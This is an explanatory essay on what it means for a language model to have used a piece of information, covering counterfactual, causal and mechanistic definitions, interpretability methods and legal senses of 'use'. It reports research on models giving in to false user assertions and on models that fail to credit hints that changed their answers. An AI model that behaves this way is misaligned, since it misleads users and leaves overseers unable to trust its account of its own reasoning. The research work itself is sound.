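# What It Means for a Model to Have Used a Piece of Information

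## The question and three cases to test the answers on

People say that a language model used a hint, used a patient's sex, gave in to a user's opinion, or used a copyrighted text. (A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and writes by repeatedly making such predictions.) All four are claims about using information, but they require different evidence because the people who make them mean different things. One speaker means that the answer would have been different without the information. Another means that the information helped cause the answer, or that it was present somewhere inside the model and affected what it computed. A lawyer may only mean that a company put the text into the training data.

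Claims about hints mostly come from experiments. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked the model DeepSeek-14B a school history question about Pope Urban II, and it correctly chose option A, on pilgrimages. When they added that a Stanford professor endorsed option C, on trade routes, the model chose C.

In medicine, one worry is that a patient's sex will affect a model's diagnosis when it shouldn't. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models, all since superseded, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 50 short case descriptions in which sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis. They gave each model a male and a female version of every case, otherwise identical, and asked for the five most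 likely diagnoses. Depending on the model, 58% to 78% of the pairs of lists differed by at least one diagnosis.

People who complain that a model gave in to a user are accusing it of sycophancy, which means giving a user's stated view more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the user asserted something false, models abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of trials.

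The claim about copyrighted text is before a federal court in Manhattan. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over "unlawful use of The Times's work to create artificial intelligence products". As Hendrix reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026), the judge will soon consider whether training on such material is fair use, the US legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The companies argue that models "learn" from the works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying.

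Official terms do little to distinguish these ideas. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "algorithmic transparency" as the extent to which people can know the factors behind an output. The possible factors it lists include the model's inner workings, its training data, the input features that affected the output, and the decisions the model would have made under different circumstances. An auditor could establish any one of these and still know little about the others.

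### How information reaches an answer

Information reaches a model's output through either the prompt or training. The prompt is the text or image that the model receives on a given occasion. Training happens earlier and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the parameters as part of the model and the prompt as an input to it, even when the prompt is a standing instruction that the developer attaches to every conversation. The professor's endorsement was in the prompt and would be gone in the next conversation. Anything a newspaper article contributed during training is in the parameters, mixed with the effects of all the other training data.

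Information about a patient's sex can come from both the prompt and the model's training. In another experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues removed every mention of sex from the case descriptions and made the models choose between "male" and "female". At the middle of three randomness settings, all four models labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology case female and every urology case male. Since the prompts didn't give the sex, the models must have learned the link between specialty and sex in training. The word "female" in a prompt presumably triggers some of the same associations.

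A model's activations lie between the prompt and the answer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes activations, which are the values that flow through the network on one particular input, from parameters, which stay fixed once the model is in service. Researchers read activations with a probe, a simple function that they fit to the activations to recover some quantity, such as whether the patient is a woman. They can also overwrite the activations. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, found that information about gender is mostly in the middle layers, and that changing it there influenced clinical predictions such as a patient's risk of depression.

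Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text is both output and input, because each fragment the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers call the text faithful if it also reflects the computation that produced the answer.

The same prompt can give different answers on different runs. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) divides the writing of each token (a word or part of a word) into two steps. The model first computes a probability for every possible next token, then a random draw, called sampling, picks one. Both steps repeat on the lengthened text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model behaves at least approximately like a fixed function from prompt to answer. Above 0, one unlikely draw early in a chain of thought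 can change the reasoning that follows and the final answer.

This makes it hard to infer much from a difference between two outputs. Tsintsiper and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and built their lists from the median ranks, but the overlap between GPT-4o mini's male and female lists still fell from 0.76 at the lowest temperature tested, 0.2, to 0.50 at the highest, 1.0. An overlap of 1 means that both lists name the same diagnoses. The patients were the same at both temperatures, so much of the extra difference probably comes from random sampling and not from the patient's sex. Comparing two male lists, each built from its own ten runs, would show how much difference sampling alone produces.

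At temperature 0, we can easily find out what a model would have answered to another prompt by running it on that prompt. Beckers defends the same procedure for higher temperatures, but there it yields several possible answers, so we can say only that the model would have answered A with a certain probability.

### Interventions and contrasts

To learn what effect a piece of information had, researchers intervene by deliberately changing an input, an internal state or the training data and observing the result. Deleting the professor's endorsement from the prompt is an intervention. So is activation patching, which Mueller (2024) illustrates with a grammar example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A researcher gives a model "The managers", for which the verb should be "are", and records the activation of one component. The researcher then gives the model "The manager", replaces that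 component's activation with the recorded one, and measures how far the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are". If it shifts, the component carries something that affects the choice of verb. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) states the general question as how the output would have differed under the intervention, given what actually happened and with all other external factors fixed.

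Any such comparison sets the actual case beside an alternative, called the contrast, and the choice of contrast determines what the result is about. Li and colleagues also tried a version of the Pope Urban question in which the user suggested the same wrong option, and the model did not switch. So the professor's hint changed the answer compared with no hint. Compared with the user's suggestion, the difference apparently came from the professor's authority, or from the firmer wording, since the user's suggestion was also milder.

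Much the same is true of sycophancy. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4% to 11% of their answers, compared with 15% to 34% when the user asserted a falsehood. Some of what looks like deference to an opinion may therefore be a response to any challenge. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares prompts that present a false claim as the user's belief with prompts that do not. Models often moved towards the claim in both cases.

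Interventions inside the model also need a well-chosen contrast. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on a cue in the prompt. The experimenter replaces the model's internal representation of that cue with the representation of a different cue. Only the change beyond that caused by a matched replacement without information about the cue's identity counts. Without this control, the effect of disturbing any heavily used part of the network could be mistaken for evidence that the explanation draws on the cue.

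### The three cases

Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question, and the prompt includes the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B." The temperature is 0, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. We compare this prompt with the same prompt without that sentence. Each case assumes facts that an auditor would have to find out in practice.

In case 1 the model answers B, but without the sentence it would have answered A. The Pope Urban question is a real example, with C instead of B. Researchers collect such examples deliberately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one method, in which they first ask the question on its own. They then randomly pick an option the model did not choose, ask again with that option attributed to a Stanford professor, and keep the question only if the model switches to that option.

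In case 2 the model answers B and would have done so without the hint. The recipe above cannot produce this case, because the professor never suggests the model's original answer. But case 2 is probably common in ordinary use, where professors and models are both often right. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) discusses a possible example, a chain of thought in which the model notes that the professor suggested B, reports a careful analysis, and says it "also" arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint, while a second language model, acting as judge, considered it independent reasoning in which the professor's suggestion was incidental. The text is equally consistent with the model having worked out the answer independently and with the hint having steered its analysis from the start, which could make this an instance of case 1.

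In case 3, a probe can read the professor's endorsement of B off the model's activations, but the model answers A with or without the sentence. Some trace of the sentence is expected, since the model has to process the prompt. The trace may have no influence on the answer, or it may push the model towards B too weakly to change the answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer changes only when the influence of a suggestion outweighs how firmly the model already held the answer.

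### Three definitions

Under the counterfactual definition, a model used a piece of information if its output would have changed had the information been absent or different. Under the causal definition, the model used the information if it was an actual cause of the output, meaning it contributed to producing that particular output, even if a backup would have produced the same output without it. Under the mechanistic definition, the model used the information if its internal states encode the information and later computation acts on that encoding to produce the output.

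| | Counterfactual | Causal | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: answers B, otherwise A | Used | Used | Used |
| Case 2: answers B, and B anyway | Not used | Used if the hint contributed to this B | Used if later computation acted on the encoded hint to produce B |
| Case 3: hint readable inside, answers A either way | Not used | Used only if the hint contributed to this A, which seems unlikely | Encoded, but used only if later computation acted on the encoding to produce A |

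All three definitions agree on case 1. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory Mueller sets out, held that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation though not necessary, so information used in the counterfactual sense is also used in the causal sense. It is used in the mechanistic sense too, because a sentence in the prompt can affect the answer only through the activations. Even so, Li and colleagues ran seven patching tests on questions of this kind and could not isolate a compact site that carried the professor's influence.

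The description of case 2 determines the counterfactual verdict but not the other two. The hint and the model's own knowledge of the subject may each have been enough to produce B (overdetermination), or one may have produced B and prevented the other from doing so (preemption).

The definitions give different answers in Case 3 if the model in some sense weighed the professor's view and rejected it, because later computation would then have acted on the encoding even though the answer didn't change. If no later computation acted on the encoding, then under the mechanistic definition the model did not use the view, however well the probe reads it.

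A fourth notion is membership, which means that an example was in a model's training data. Membership concerns how the model was made and doesn't depend on what the model later answers. The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) describes the case against OpenAI and Microsoft as one about "illegal use of books to build ChatGPT and Copilot". Here "use" refers to something a company did before the finished model answered any questions.

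## The counterfactual view: information is used if the output would have changed without it

When a computer program rejects a loan application, the applicant will probably want to know whether a higher income or a different address would have changed the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain an automated decision well enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be a suitable explanation.

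The counterfactual definition of use answers the applicant's question directly, and outsiders can test it. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can change one, run it again and compare the answers, even if the company keeps the parameters secret. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) makes this case for systems in general. It proves a connection between information flow and causation, so an analyst who controls only some of a system's inputs can use ordinary experiments and statistics to find out what information the system uses.

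The method can also find influences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named a and b. In another case, replacing "I'm hooked on being accepted" with "I love being accepted" changed a story of psychological decline into a lighthearted comedy. An AI agent proposed and ran these edits for about one or two dollars per investigation.

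Karvonen and colleagues also asked a second model to predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour, with or without tools that read the first model's activations. None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. The experiment excluded tools that alter activations, so its results don't apply to patching.

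### From Lewis to the language model

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) defined counterfactual dependence in terms of possible worlds. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Closeness means overall resemblance, which Lewis admitted is vague. When two events both happened, the second depends on the first if the second would not have happened without the first.

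For a prompt that includes "A professor thinks the answer is B", the closest alternative is presumably the same prompt, given to the same model, without that sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that Lewis's theory holds the past fixed until about the moment of the change. An experimenter who deletes only that sentence does the same. Lewis's approach rules out reasoning that the professor would have kept quiet only if the question had been harder, and that the model might have answered a harder question differently.

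Lewis also defined dependence between whole families of alternatives. The reading of a working barometer depends on the air pressure because each of many possible pressures would have produced its own reading. A model that picks whichever option the professor names depends on the professor's hint in this way. A model that switches to B when the professor says B, but would have ignored an endorsement of C or D, depends on the hint in a much weaker sense.

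Computer security has a similar idea called noninterference, which *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced to state which users must not affect what other users see. In a military system, for example, someone without clearance should learn nothing from what people with clearance do. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence of commands leaves the second group's output unchanged. This condition also covers every other change to the first group's commands. If two sequences differ only in those commands, deleting them makes the sequences identical, so the second group must see the same output from both.

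For a language model, this means that a piece of the input matters if some change to it, with the rest held fixed, changes the output. One edit that changes the output shows that the piece matters, but however many edits leave the output the same, another might change it. This is why Goguen and Meseguer wanted to prove noninterference from a description of the system. An auditor of a language model usually has only the edits they tried. Noninterference is also a claim about everything a system might do, so showing that a patient's sex can affect some diagnosis does not show that it affected a particular patient's diagnosis.

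### The total effect

These definitions assume that the same input always gives the same output. Lewis later extended his definition to chance events. In the revised version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one event depends on a second if the first would have been much less likely without the second. Suppose someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial was a cause of the explosion, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

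For a model that samples its answers, the corresponding quantity is the total effect:

total effect = p(output with the information) − p(output without it)

Suppose the model answers B in 80 of 100 runs with the professor's sentence and in 50 of 100 runs without it. The estimated total effect is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.43, so the sentence almost certainly made B more likely. If we had run each prompt only ten times and got 8 Bs with the sentence and 5 without it, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.70, and we couldn't be confident that the sentence had any effect.

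The total effect describes the model's tendencies. It doesn't identify which of the 80 Bs came from the hint, but it sets a minimum for the share that did (the attributable fraction). On Beckers's account, we can't infer anything from the answer we got about which answer the model would have drawn from a different prompt. Rival methods keep the random numbers fixed, so that each response has a single counterpart. These methods need access to the sampling procedure, and they tend to produce counterparts that resemble the actual response. Beckers considers this useful for some purposes but a drawback when looking for explanations, where the aim is to find small changes to the prompt that produce a very different output.

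Researchers who want a yes-or-no answer have to choose a cutoff. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) generate four answers without the suggestion. If the model originally gave the suggested answer and at most one of the four matches it, they call the suggestion influential. If three or four match, they call it non-influential, and if two match, they leave the case out. This rule works well for a model that nearly always gives the same answer. But the model in the example above says B half the time without the hint, so two auditors could apply the rule to the same response and reach opposite conclusions. It would call the hint influential with probability 5/16, non-influential with probability 5/16, and otherwise give no verdict.

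Karvonen and colleagues avoid borderline cases by counting an edit as effective only if it shifts the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it shifts the rate by at most 15. The 30-point shift in our example would count as neither.

### Without the information, or with something else?

"Without the hint" can mean several things. The table continues the invented example with two more versions of the prompt.

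| Sentence in the prompt | Answers of B in 100 runs | Effect of the hint compared with this version |
|---|---|---|
| "A professor thinks the answer is B." | 80 | |
| No such sentence | 50 | 0.30 |
| "A professor has read this question." | 75 | 0.05 |
| "A professor thinks the answer is A." | 30 | 0.50 |

Deleting the sentence shows the effect of including it. Replacing it with neutral text that still mentions a professor shows the effect of the endorsement itself, which here is too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps B is the right answer, and any mention of a professor makes this model more careful and so more likely to choose it. Reversing the endorsement has the largest effect, so the model's answer does depend on which option the professor prefers. An auditor who reported only one of these results could make the hint look unimportant or decisive, depending on which one they reported.

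Changing a patient's sex raises the same problem. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an intervention ill-defined because it can be worded in many ways, each of which also changes the text in other respects. They took 919 medical exam questions in which sex should not matter and swapped all the gendered words. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence, altering about as much of the text, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small difference but probably a real one.

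The choice of comparison also affected their reanalysis of an earlier study of medical triage. When the edits were compared with paraphrases of matching size, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect, all of them for more colourful language. When the edits were compared with adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment", both colourful and hesitant language seemed to matter, but those edits also changed far more words than the added sentence did. Sex had no detectable effect in either comparison.

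These results give good reason to doubt that the models are especially sensitive to sex, but they don't rule out that individual diagnoses depended on it. If a deterministic model changes a patient's diagnosis when "male" is replaced with "female", then the diagnosis depended on the stated sex, even if a harmless rewording might also have changed it. Yang and colleagues also warn that a paraphrase can alter the meaning of a medical note, which would make real effects harder to detect.

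Whether the model used the information also depends on whether we count its probabilities or its final answer as the output. In another of their experiments, Qwen3-32B classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Making the person female cut the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%, but the model usually gave one occupation such a high probability that its answer hardly ever changed.

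Finally, the rest of the prompt can change how much a piece of information affects the output. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested how Google's Gemma 4 responds when a header presents a text as coming from an authority. Deleting a cue that encouraged the model to copy an answer from the text increased the header's influence. An auditor who left the cue in place would have underestimated how much the header can influence the model.

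### What a model could use and what it does use

Information can be useful in principle and still make no difference to a particular model. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured usable information by training one model with some earlier text and another without it, then comparing how well they predicted the next word. Their example is a text that gives a scrambled version of a password and then the password itself. The scrambled version almost completely determines the password, but it contains no usable information because no known efficient program can unscramble it.

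To find out which features of the text were useful, they damaged it in various ways and trained a new model on each damaged version. The ablated information is the share of the text's benefit that the damage removes:

ablated information = (error with damaged text − error with full text) / (error with no text − error with full text)

A value of 0 means that the damage cost nothing, and 1 means that the text might as well not have been there.

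The experiments used small GPT-2-type models trained on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. When the damaged text was at least 256 tokens back, shuffling all its words removed 84% of the usable information. Shuffling words only within groups of three removed 41%, and reordering whole sentences removed 14%. Deleting everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs improved predictions slightly, perhaps because the model had less irrelevant detail to memorise. When the damaged text was closer, deleting everything except nouns removed 20% of the usable information.

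But all these figures come from models trained on damaged text. When O'Connor and Andreas damaged the text only during testing, for a model trained on intact text, deleting words hurt its predictions much more. A model trained on text without small words like "the" and "of" could predict almost as well without them, but this model's predictions depended on them, probably because text without them was so unlike its training text.

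The counterfactual definition concerns the model we actually have, so the relevant experiment is to remove the information from the prompt and see whether that model's output changes. Comparing models trained with and without some material matters for claims about training data. When information is removed from a prompt, however, the output may change because the prompt has become strange rather than because it has lost something informative.

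The 2021 percentages come from models that are now very old, but later work has found the same kind of sensitivity in newer ones. Yang and colleagues paraphrased medical cases for Llama 3.1 8B, intending to preserve their meaning. When the question was whether the patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) studies how context that contains no evidence about the answer makes models perform worse. Under the counterfactual definition, a model "uses" such context if its answer would have differed without it, even though the context only did harm.

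### The three cases

When the professor's sentence is deleted at temperature 0, its total effect on answer B is 1 in case 1 and 0 in cases 2 and 3, so the model used the hint only in case 1. Reversing the hint instead might give a different result in case 2, where the model answers B with or without it. If the model would have answered C when the professor recommended C, its answer depended on which option the professor named, even though it would still have answered B if the professor had said nothing.

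Zhou and colleagues defend the verdict that the model did not use the hint in case 2. They argue that if a user suggests an answer the model would have given anyway, the model independently corroborates the user, and crediting the suggestion would obscure this. Knowing whether the agreement is independent is useful to anyone who wants a second opinion, but models are bad at reporting it. Nine of the eleven leading models they tested credited the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced the answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had not influenced the answer.

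Two different models fit case 2. One works out B for itself and ignores the professor's suggestion. The other copies the professor's answer, and would have worked out B for itself only if nobody had suggested an answer. Deleting the hint leaves the answer at B for both, so the test gives the same result for each. Mueller argues that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when a backup would have produced the same effect, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a suggestion they label non-influential may still have affected the model's internal processing.

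A user who only wants to know what the model would have said on its own can ignore the difference, but it matters to an auditor because the second model will probably copy the professor's mistakes too. When GPT-5 mini credited a suggestion it supposedly didn't need, it may sometimes have been right about where its answer came from.

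## The causal view: a factor can contribute even when a backup exists

In case 2, the model that copied the professor got its answer from the hint, although it would have worked out the same answer without one. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a well-known example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Suzy clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. This is called preemption, which means that one factor produces the outcome and thereby keeps a backup from producing it.

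In overdetermination, both factors act, and each is enough on its own to produce the outcome. For example, lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match there, and either alone would have burned the forest down. If a cause must be something without which the fire wouldn't have happened, neither the lightning nor the match caused it.

To apply the causal definition of use to such cases, we need an account of actual causes that doesn't rely only on removing one factor and looking at the result.

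### Halpern's definition

Halpern uses variables to describe a situation and equations to determine each variable's value from the others. The simplest model of the bottle has one equation: the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. This treats the two children alike, so it can't explain why we blame Suzy. Halpern therefore adds a variable for each rock, representing whether it hits the intact bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit.

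A factor is then a cause of an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome while some other variables stay at their actual values. In symbols, X = x is an actual cause of the outcome φ, in a model M with background conditions u, if three conditions hold:

1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ
2. (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some alternative value x′ and some set of other variables W whose actual values are w
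3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

The sign ⊨ means the statement after it is true in the model, ← means we set a variable to a value, and ¬ means "not". The first condition requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. X can stand for several variables at once, and the third condition removes the irrelevant ones. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

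Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because the bottle still shatters without it, whichever variables we hold fixed. The definition also lets us hold nothing fixed, which gives the ordinary counterfactual test.

The definition gives a different result for the forest fire. Removing either the lightning or the match alone leaves the fire burning, so only the two together meet the definition, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. Under two earlier versions of the definition, the analyst could suppose that the match had not fallen, so the lightning counted as a cause by itself. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in the new sense. Being part of a cause is probably enough to count as use, since the factor did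 contribute.

### The bank that never looked at the credit score

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, apply the definition to an imaginary bank. The bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects all women without a check:

check = applicant is male

check failed = check and bad credit

loan = applicant is male and not check failed

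Alice, who has bad credit, applies and gets no loan. The table shows what happens when we change one fact about her.

| Change | Held at its actual value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Male instead of female | Nothing | Denied, because he fails the check |
| Male instead of female | No failed check | Granted |
| Good credit instead of bad | Any choice of variables | Denied |

Neither her gender nor her credit made a difference by the ordinary counterfactual test. By Halpern's definition, her gender was a cause and her credit was not, which fits the fact that nobody looked at her credit. For Bob, a man with bad credit, the definition counts credit as a cause but not gender. The bank checked his credit and would have given him the loan if it had been good.

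This bank lends only to men with good credit. Another bank might check credit first and ask about gender only if the applicant passes. It would make the same decisions, but Alice's bad credit would cause her rejection there. An auditor who can only submit applications can't tell the two banks apart. Unlike the counterfactual definition, the causal one requires some knowledge of what happens between input and output.

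The problem remains when the example involves chance. In a second version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, rejects everyone it doesn't check, and occasionally departs from the result of the check. A woman with bad credit never gets a loan. Her chance would rise to 4.5% if she were a man and to 18% if she had good credit. Measured by total effect, credit matters four times as much as gender, even if the bank never checked Alice's credit. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a score that averages over many choices of what to hold fixed, and on it her gender scores higher than her credit.

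### Mueller's two arguments

Mueller argues that the same difficulties arise inside neural networks. To find the components behind a behaviour, researchers often use ablation, which means removing a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and either can push a third neuron, which predicts country names, close to its maximum activation. Removing either of the first two changes little, so a researcher who removes one component at a time may conclude that neither matters. With preemption, the researcher can remove a component already known to matter and see which one takes over. With overdetermination, it is harder to know which component to remove first.

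Mueller's second argument is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, which means C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. The boulder is not a cause of the survival under Halpern's definition either, because without the boulder the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed.

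A hint can work like the boulder. Suppose a professor's wrong suggestion makes a model check its reasoning, and the check keeps it at answer A, which it would also have given without the suggestion. The check depended on the suggestion and, with the suggestion present, the answer depended on the check. It doesn't follow that the suggestion caused the answer. An auditor therefore can't prove that a model used a hint just by showing that the hint changed an internal state and that this state affected the answer.

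Mueller thinks that such chains hold if all the information must pass through the middle state and the first factor can fully control that state, but sees no reason to expect this of single neurons. The intermediate steps are still worth studying. In the small model Pythia 70M, earlier work had found a component that helps continue numbered lists, but not what led to it. By tracing what affected that component as well as the final answer, Mueller found a sequence from detectors of particular numbers to detectors of increasing series.

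### Redundancy in real networks

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three reduces the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing these as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

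Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when components are measured one at a time in the intact model. To find backups, they measure how much damage removing each component does, first with the three main heads in place and then without them. Ranking components by how much this damage increased separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

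McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found something similar for whole layers: when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This looks like Billy's rock hitting after Suzy's has missed, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They weakened and reversed the main signal behind the verdict in steps, rather than just deleting it. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those pushed against it. These 52 components already push against the correct verdict in a normal run. When the main signal weakens, they push back less, which looks like a repair.

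In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task behaved this way. Gong and colleagues compared the model only with the heads present and with them removed, so their results can't distinguish a backup that switches on from one that responds in proportion. If the proportional account is right, many supposed backups affect the output all along and so are not preempted. On either account, the effect of removing a component understates its contribution.

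Later layers also counteract earlier ones in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In the paper's interventions, a stronger contribution led to a stronger reversal. So one layer can add information about a hint, and the next can partly remove that information.

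True overdetermination is harder to establish. In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) have since identified groups of connections in GPT-2 small that behave like the lightning and the match. Removing one connection has little effect, and the connections in a group mostly come from components with the same function. But connections whose effects add up contributed much more to the output, which supports Mueller's impression.

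In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2 that each solve the name task perfectly when everything else is switched off. The sets contain 2,351 connections between them and share only 96. The researchers take this as evidence that redundancy is part of the model's normal operation. Yet removing the first set reduces accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remain. Evidently, the second set can do the task alone but doesn't act as a ready backup when only the first set is removed.

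### Choosing variables and limiting causes

The most serious objection to Halpern's definition is that what counts as a cause depends on which variables the analyst chooses. If we add a variable to the forest fire example that records whether the match alone started the fire, the lightning becomes a cause and the match is no longer even part of one. Halpern regards this as a strength, because the variables in a model show which differences we care about. But two auditors can then agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about what it used. They have less freedom in choosing variables for a neural network than for a forest fire, since they can inspect the whole computation, but they still have to decide whether to describe it in terms of neurons, attention heads or layers.

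The choice of what to hold fixed can also lead to strange results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no danger without it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that equations alone don't settle what causes what, and added a theory of what normally happens. An analyst can then disregard alternatives that are too abnormal, such as the assassin adding poison without an antidote. This reply might also threaten the verdict on Alice, since it would break the bank's own rules for a man with bad credit not to fail the check. Urbaniak and colleagues' second argument for that verdict is that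 her credit didn't influence any step that led to her rejection.

Finding the right variables to hold fixed also takes a lot of computation. Halpern proves that even deciding whether a single factor is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, an exact search exceeded its one-hour limit at 17 variables. Their sampling method still identified causes correctly 85% of the time with 89 variables, but sampling can miss a cause that only a rare choice of fixed variables would reveal.

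Researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons for each of a series of two-step questions, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. For that question, replacing the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question about the film's main character made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so. So even a complete search may find many causes rather than a single one.

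On this view, nearly everything in a prompt may count as used. If we take a model's exact probabilities as the output, changing almost any token will alter them slightly. If we take only the final answer, many tokens may still be parts of causes. Halpern discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Switching one vote would not have changed the winner, but switching eight of the winner's votes would have. Any eight of those 17 votes therefore form a cause, and each of the 17 is part of one.

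One solution is to count only effects above a certain size. This removes trivial influences, but Mueller points out that it also makes redundant causes easier to miss, because each may fall below the threshold. Another is to grade responsibility. Urbaniak and colleagues describe a measure by Chockler and Halpern:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. In the election, seven of the 17 winning voters would have to switch before the result depended on any one of the others, so each of the 17 has a responsibility of 1/8. In a vote of 10 to 9, each winning vote has a responsibility of 1. The lightning and the match each have a responsibility of 1/2.

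Grading works well when many small factors combine, but not always. Suppose a prompt includes the instruction "Ignore any professor's opinion" but no professor's opinion. If adding such an opinion would have changed the answer without the instruction, then the instruction is part of a cause of the answer, with a responsibility of 1/2, even though there was no opinion to ignore. To exclude it, we would again have to decide which alternatives are too far-fetched to consider.

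### What settles case 2

Whether the professor's hint was a cause in case 2 depends on how the model reached B this time.

| How the model reached B | Was the hint a cause? |
|---|---|
| It copied the professor and did not work out the answer | Yes |
| It worked out the answer and disregarded the professor | No |
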